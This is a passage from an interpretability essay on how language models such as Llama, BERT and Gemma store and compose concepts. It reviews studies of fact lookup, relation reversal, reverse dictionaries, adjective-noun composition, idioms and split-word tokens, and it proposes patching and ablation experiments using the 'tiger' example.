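The model could store "a tiger is a cat" once and use it for every question, or store it separately for different wordings, properties and directions.

A model probably does much of the same computation for different wordings of a question. A left-to-right model processes "tiger" without seeing the words that follow, so the enrichment at "tiger" is the same in "A tiger is a kind of" and "A tiger belongs to the family of". In Pythia-2.8B, the lookup of an athlete's sport also did not depend on earlier context. Knowledge neurons can still vary with the wording of a question, perhaps because later steps differ.

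Different facts about the same thing seem to be more separate. Different facts about Michael Jordan depended on different neurons, and the links from "tiger" to "cat" and to "striped" may too. A model could in principle reach a broader category through a narrower one, getting from "tiger" to "animal" through "cat". *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) describes a test of this by Lin and Ng. When their classifier correctly recognised both links in such a chain from BERT's vectors, it also recognised the link from the first word to the last in about 80% of cases. The errors could come from BERT or the classifier.

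Sakata and colleagues tested the same idea by changing only an item's direct category. When they changed a place's country from Israel to Morocco, Llama 3.1 8B also preferred "Northern Africa" to "Western Asia" and "Africa" to "Asia". In tests where all three levels should change, the model's preference changed for the country in 30% of cases, the region in 56% and the continent in 63%. If the model worked out the continent from the country, the continent should not change more often than the country. The direction for "Morocco" more likely already includes a component for "Africa", as Park and colleagues' geometry would predict.

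A link from "tiger" to "cat" also does not provide one from "cat" to "tiger". If a rank-one piece of a weight matrix reads the direction v and writes u, the reverse link requires another piece that reads u and writes v. Similar token vectors associate the two words in both directions because their dot product is symmetric. A model could therefore associate the words through similar vectors and still use separate weights for the link in each direction.

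Tests that reverse a relation are consistent with this possibility but don't prove it. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) trained probes on sentences such as "The word animal relates to dog" and then reversed the words and the label. It concluded that the models represent the relation unevenly, favouring the link labelled as leading to the more general term. The five models that Hanna and colleagues studied were 93% to 97% accurate in going from country to capital, but 84% to 87% accurate in the other direction. The scores could differ even if both directions used the same weights, because one question may be harder.

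ROME's failures with reversed statements and synonyms are also limited evidence, because an edit adds a fact in one form, while ordinary text contains both "tigers are cats" and "cats such as tigers". The evidence is even more limited for synonyms of "tiger" itself. "Panthera tigris" has different tokens, so early layers would need a separate lookup, though it could lead to the same later vector. Xiong averaged the vectors of synonyms before testing them, which hides any difference between them.

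Patching could test the tiger example directly, because a lion is a cat without stripes and a zebra has stripes but is not a cat. A researcher could replace the activations at "tiger" with those at "lion" and check whether "striped" becomes less likely while "cat" does not, then use "zebra" to test the reverse. Repeating this for each early layer and neuron would show whether the two attributes have separate sources. Running the same tests on "Panthera tigris" would show which of those sources the synonym shares.

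## From a description to a concept: how words are combined

To get from "tiger" to "striped", a model has to add information to a single word. To get from "large striped cat" to "tiger", it can use information already in the text, but no single word is enough. A lion is also a large cat, and a zebra is also large and striped. The model therefore needs weights that respond to the combination.

### A neuron for three attributes

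An invented example shows how one feedforward neuron could do this. Suppose the vector at some position has separate directions for "large", "striped" and "cat", each with a strength of 1 if the attribute is present and 0 if it is not. The neuron gives each direction a weight of 1 and adds a constant, called a bias, of −2.5:

activation = max(0, large + striped + cat − 2.5)

With all three attributes, the activation is 3 − 2.5 = 0.5. With only two, the sum is −0.5 and the neuron outputs zero. If its output weights point in the "tiger" direction, the neuron makes "tiger" more likely after a description of a large striped cat, but not after one of a lion or a zebra.

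This works only if the strengths stay close to 1. If "striped" had a strength of 1.8 for a zebra, the neuron would be active (1 + 1.8 − 2.5 = 0.3) even though a zebra is not a cat. A real model would more likely spread this computation across many neurons, and a decomposition of its weights might show the same function as a group of subcomponents.

Attention first has to bring the three attributes to one position. In a left-to-right model, this can happen at "cat" in "a large striped cat", because both adjectives come earlier, but not until "striped" in "a cat that is large and striped".

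Grammar also matters, because "a cat that fears large striped animals" contains the same three words but does not describe a tiger. If attention heads collected all three attributes at the last position, the neuron would be active for this phrase too, because it receives only their sum. The heads could avoid this by following grammatical links, as some heads in BERT and GPT-2 XL do, so that "large" and "striped" go to "animals" and not to "cat". They could also write "large" in one direction when it describes the cat and in another when it describes something else.

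### Naming things from their descriptions

A reverse dictionary takes a description and returns the word for it. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, used this task to test 15 language models. Each prompt contained up to 48 examples of a description followed by an arrow and the right word, and ended with a new description and an arrow. The model then had to produce the exact word or a listed synonym. For "a small very thin pancake", the answer is "crepe". Most of the descriptions came from THINGS, a database of 1,854 concrete objects.

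Accuracy stopped rising at about 12 to 24 examples. On a separate set of 200 descriptions written by people, Llama 2 13B was right 74% of the time, compared with 43% for RoBERTa, an older model that other researchers had trained for the task. A larger study by much of the same group, *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), found that Llama 3 70B was right 79.5% of the time with one example and 89.5% with 24. Another 66 models showed similar trends.

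These scores do not show that the models combine the words grammatically. In the 2024 experiments, shuffling all the words in a description lowered performance by only 18%. "Pancake", "thin" and "small" suggest a crepe in any order. A harder test would use descriptions with the same words but different meanings, such as "a house for a dog" (a kennel) and "a dog for a house" (a watchdog).

The 2024 study also compared the models' scores with their accuracy on BLiMP and found no clear relationship. But nearly all the models did about equally well on BLiMP, which makes a relationship hard to detect. The result therefore doesn't show that naming things from descriptions needs no grammar.

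A model could also have memorised dictionary definitions during training, so the 2025 study added three new descriptions of each object, which GPT-3.5 wrote and people checked. The results were consistent. The researchers also gave Llama 3 70B a misleading example that paired the description it had to name with a meaningless label, such as a random letter. With no other examples, the model copied the label. As the researchers added correct examples for other objects, it increasingly gave the right word instead. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence against a rigid lookup table from descriptions to words. It shows that the model can do more than copy from the prompt, but the right word could still come from a lookup table in the weights.

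To examine the concept itself, Xu and colleagues took the vector at the final arrow in the second-to-last layer. A simple classifier that compares each vector with the average for every category (such as animals or food) put 90.6% of the objects in the right category, versus 77.9% for fastText, a method similar to word2vec. However, the model is about to produce the word at this point, so the vector does not show which weights combined the description. They acknowledge in the 2024 paper that they do not explain the mechanism by which the models do the task. In 2025 they added that models do not necessarily use these representations when they generate ordinary text.

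### Looking for the layers that combine words

Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2024), in *The Mechanics of Conceptual Interpretation in GPT Models*, applied causal tracing, the noise-and-restore method behind ROME, to definitions such as "work done by one person or group that benefits another", which defines "service". Feedforward layers mattered mostly at particular words of the definition, while the effects of attention were spread out and stronger in higher layers. They conclude that no single step maps a definition to its word.

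That is plausible, but the method is too coarse to rule out that a small set of weights is decisive. In GPT-J, they restored ten feedforward layers at once, more than a third of the total. They also found that the residual stream mattered most at the last token in the top layers, but this is expected because any model's answer has to be available there.

In *Where Do LLMs Compose Meaning?*, Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2026) later tested whether words and phrases already work as single units at a given layer. They replaced the vectors of all the tokens in a word or phrase with one vector, such as their average or the last token's vector, and let the model continue with the shorter sequence. If the model has already combined the tokens, this should reduce accuracy only a little. They used only items the model had answered correctly before the tokens were merged. The table shows how much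 accuracy at naming a term from its definition fell when they merged the tokens of each word.

| Depth in the model | Llama 3 8B, average | Llama 3 8B, last token | Qwen 3B, average | Qwen 3B, last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25.0% | 100.0% | 12.3% | 14.9% |
| 25% | 5.9% | 94.6% | 8.6% | 17.9% |
| 75% | 3.4% | 60.4% | 4.0% | 5.3% |
| 100% | 1.8% | 8.4% | 0.4% | 0.5% |

Merging tokens into whole phrases also caused large drops, especially in Gemma 2B and the Llama models. Aljaafari and colleagues conclude that models combine meaning across many layers rather than forming stable phrases in any single layer.

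The drops may have other causes, though. Merging gives the later layers vectors unlike any they received in training, and it shortens the text, so a model could fail even if it had already combined the words. The gap between 5.9% and 94.6% in Llama 3 is particularly hard to explain by word composition alone, because most common English words are one token in this model, and for those words the average and the last token are the same vector. Keeping only the last token may have removed something the whole model depends on, such as the vector of the first token, which often receives much of the attention in such models. In Qwen, which shows no such gap, keeping the last token's vector at 75% depth caused a drop of only 5.3%, so by then that vector seems to contain most of what the model needs from a word.

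### Adjectives do not always add an attribute

A model has to interpret "large" relative to the noun, because a large cat is smaller than a small elephant. The three-attribute neuron doesn't capture this, since "large" contributes the same thing to it whatever the noun is. Other adjectives, such as "alleged", cancel part of the noun's meaning, so an alleged thief may not be a thief.

*Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) tested such inferences in 12 models from four families. One task is to recognise that a red car is a red vehicle but a small elephant is not a small animal. Another uses compounds such as "trenchcoat", which is a kind of coat, and "turncoat", which is not. For tasks like the first, the researchers trained linear probes on the models' activations. The probes did better than chance in all the models, and usually did best in the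 middle layers. The models' own answers, however, were often poor and varied greatly. On a task with sentences like "The runner set a new record", Llama 2 7B scored 78.0 and its instruction-tuned version scored 18.0.

Dhar and colleagues describe this as a divergence between what models represent and what they can do. Some of the divergence may simply be due to models failing to follow the prompt, rather than failing to combine the words. On the task with cars and elephants, five of the 12 models scored exactly 33.33, the score a model gets by giving the same answer to every question in a balanced yes-or-no test. The researchers also point out that they did not test whether the models use what the probes found.

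The vectors of whole compounds can be fairly simple functions of their parts. In *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?*, Nagar, Rawal and colleagues compared six ways of predicting a compound's vector from its words' vectors, including addition and multiplication, in BERT and three newer embedding models. Ridge regression, which learns a weighted combination, worked best. This is consistent with a model that keeps "large", "striped" and "cat" as recognisable components of the result. It does not show whether the model also derives "tiger" from them, because a weighted sum does not apply a threshold as the neuron does.

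### Idioms and split words

In some phrases, the individual words do not determine the meaning. Nothing about kicking or buckets implies that "kicked the bucket" means "died", so the model has to learn this meaning separately.

In *Anatomy of an Idiom*, Gomes (2025) traced eight English idioms through Gemma 2 2B. To detect the figurative meaning, Gomes compared the vector at the end of "That was a piece of cake" with the one at the end of "That was easy". By layer 4, their similarity was about 0.6, while the similarity for variants such as "a slice of cake" stayed below 0.45. Gomes then replaced connections between attention heads and tokens with those from the variants, and kept those whose replacement changed the similarity.

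Attention between the words of an idiom mattered mainly in layers 0 to 2, and the figurative meaning appeared in layers 3 to 5, nearly always at the idiom's last token. Some heads were important for several idioms. Replacing the connections of head 0 in layer 2 lowered the similarity by 0.09 to 0.20 for six of the eight idioms, but had no notable effect for "a piece of cake" or "rocket science".

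These "Idiom Heads" seem to respond to particular idioms rather than to idioms in general. In head 0, the match between the query at "bucket" and the key at "kicked" was 72, compared with 50 for "hit", 22 for "faced" and 10 for "missed". Each idiom therefore uses its own direction within the same head. Gomes searched for circuits only in idioms, so the heads might also link the words of familiar literal phrases. The study covers a single model and deliberately leaves out the processing within each position, so it does not identify the weights that turn "kicked the bucket" into "died". Those weights are probably in the feedforward layers.

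A word that the tokenizer splits into several pieces poses a similar problem, because the meaning of "poor" does not follow from "po" and "or". *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) split words that are normally one token in Llama 2 7B and compared the vector at the last piece with the vector for the whole word in a late layer. The model recovered "poor" well (similarity 0.91) but not "error" from "err" and "or" (0.48).

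Because both words end in the same piece, any difference at "or" has to arrive through attention. Busigin and Pinter copied attention outputs from successful words into failed ones with the same ending. Copying layer 1's attention output moved the result 53% of the way to the successful word, more than any other single component. They then used pairs that share the first piece, such as "folder" and "food". Copying the attention output moved the result only 1% of the way, while copying layer 1's feedforward output moved it 53%. Attention thus brings in the earlier piece, and the feedforward layer combines it with the last one.

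The same two steps occurred in all 12 models tested, although some models spread them over more layers. Words split into more pieces also needed more layers, with most of the information in place by layer 2 for two-piece words and by layer 6 for six-piece words. The middle pieces passed on information from the first.

It is less clear whether the feedforward layer looks the word up or computes it. When the researchers gradually scaled the layer's output from zero to its normal size, the similarity rose smoothly, and they argue that this rules out retrieval of a discrete entry. But scaling the output would have a smooth effect even if it came from a lookup table. Scaling the signal from attention would be a better test, because a table might respond suddenly once the signal was strong enough. *From Tokens to Words* (2024), which favors lookup, also describes a less rigid form of it, a "soft"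 inner lexicon in which several vectors together form a word and more than one layer can store it.

Models may not combine an adjective with a noun the way they combine the pieces of a split word. As a control, Busigin and Pinter used word pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat". Copying the attention output closed only 6% of the gap for these pairs, compared with 51% for split words on the same measure. But "the" and "a" barely change what "cat" refers to, so comparing "striped cat" with "spotted cat" would be more informative.

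### Stored concepts and concepts computed on the spot

A model has a stored concept of a tiger if some of its weights respond specifically to tigers and add facts missing from the description, such as that tigers live in Asia. A concept computed on the spot contains only what follows from its parts and from general knowledge about them. A model can presumably form the concept of a large striped teapot this way, even though few texts mention one.

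Models have to rely on stored meanings for idioms and for words split into several tokens. For "large striped cat", a model could retrieve a stored meaning, combine the attributes, or combine them first and then use the result to reach a stored concept. The Golden Gate Bridge feature that Beckmann and Queloz discuss responds to descriptions in several languages and to images of the bridge, which suggests that this last route exists for some concepts.

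### An experiment for "tiger"

A researcher could first find a "tiger" direction by comparing the vectors after "tiger" with those after "lion", "zebra" and other animals. Let T be the strength of this direction at the end of a description in a given layer. The next step is to check whether "large" and "striped" together add more than they do separately:

extra = T(large striped cat) − T(large cat) − T(striped cat) + T(cat)

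If each attribute simply adds 1, the result is 3 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 0. The invented neuron gives 0.5 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 0.5. A positive result means that some weights respond to the combination, and the layer where it first appears indicates where to look for them. The same calculation with "dog" in place of "cat" would show whether the response is specific to cats. The phrase "A cat that fears large striped animals" should not produce the response.

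The researcher would then test for knowledge that the description does not contain. Suppose the researcher replaces the vector at "tiger" in "The tiger lives in" with the vector from the end of "large striped cat". If "Asia" stays as likely as before, but does not when the vector comes from "large spotted dog", the model has probably retrieved the same stored concept from the description as from the name. If "striped" and "cat" remain likely continuations in other sentences but "Asia" does not stay likely in this one, the model has only combined the attributes.

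Removing the neurons that produce the extra response (ablation) could confirm the result. If the concept is stored, the model should no longer produce "tiger" and "Asia" after the description but should still treat the animal as a large striped cat. If the removal impairs the model's handling of "large striped teapot" just as much, the neurons belong to a general mechanism for combining words.

The method also needs to be tested on a case where the answer is known. A researcher could invent an animal, say a small green horse called a "blick" that lives in Peru, and run the tests before and after training the model on texts about blicks. Before training, the tests should find only a combination that the model computes from the words "small green horse". Afterwards, they should detect a stored concept, and comparing the model's weights from before and after training would show where it is stored.

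The training texts would have to include sentences that lead from the description to the name as well as from the name to the description. *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing* (2023) tested 902 edits to the definitions of concepts and found that even methods that changed a definition did relatively poorly when the model had to judge the reverse statement. A model that learns only "a blick is a small green horse" might therefore fail to name a blick from its description, even though it has stored the concept.
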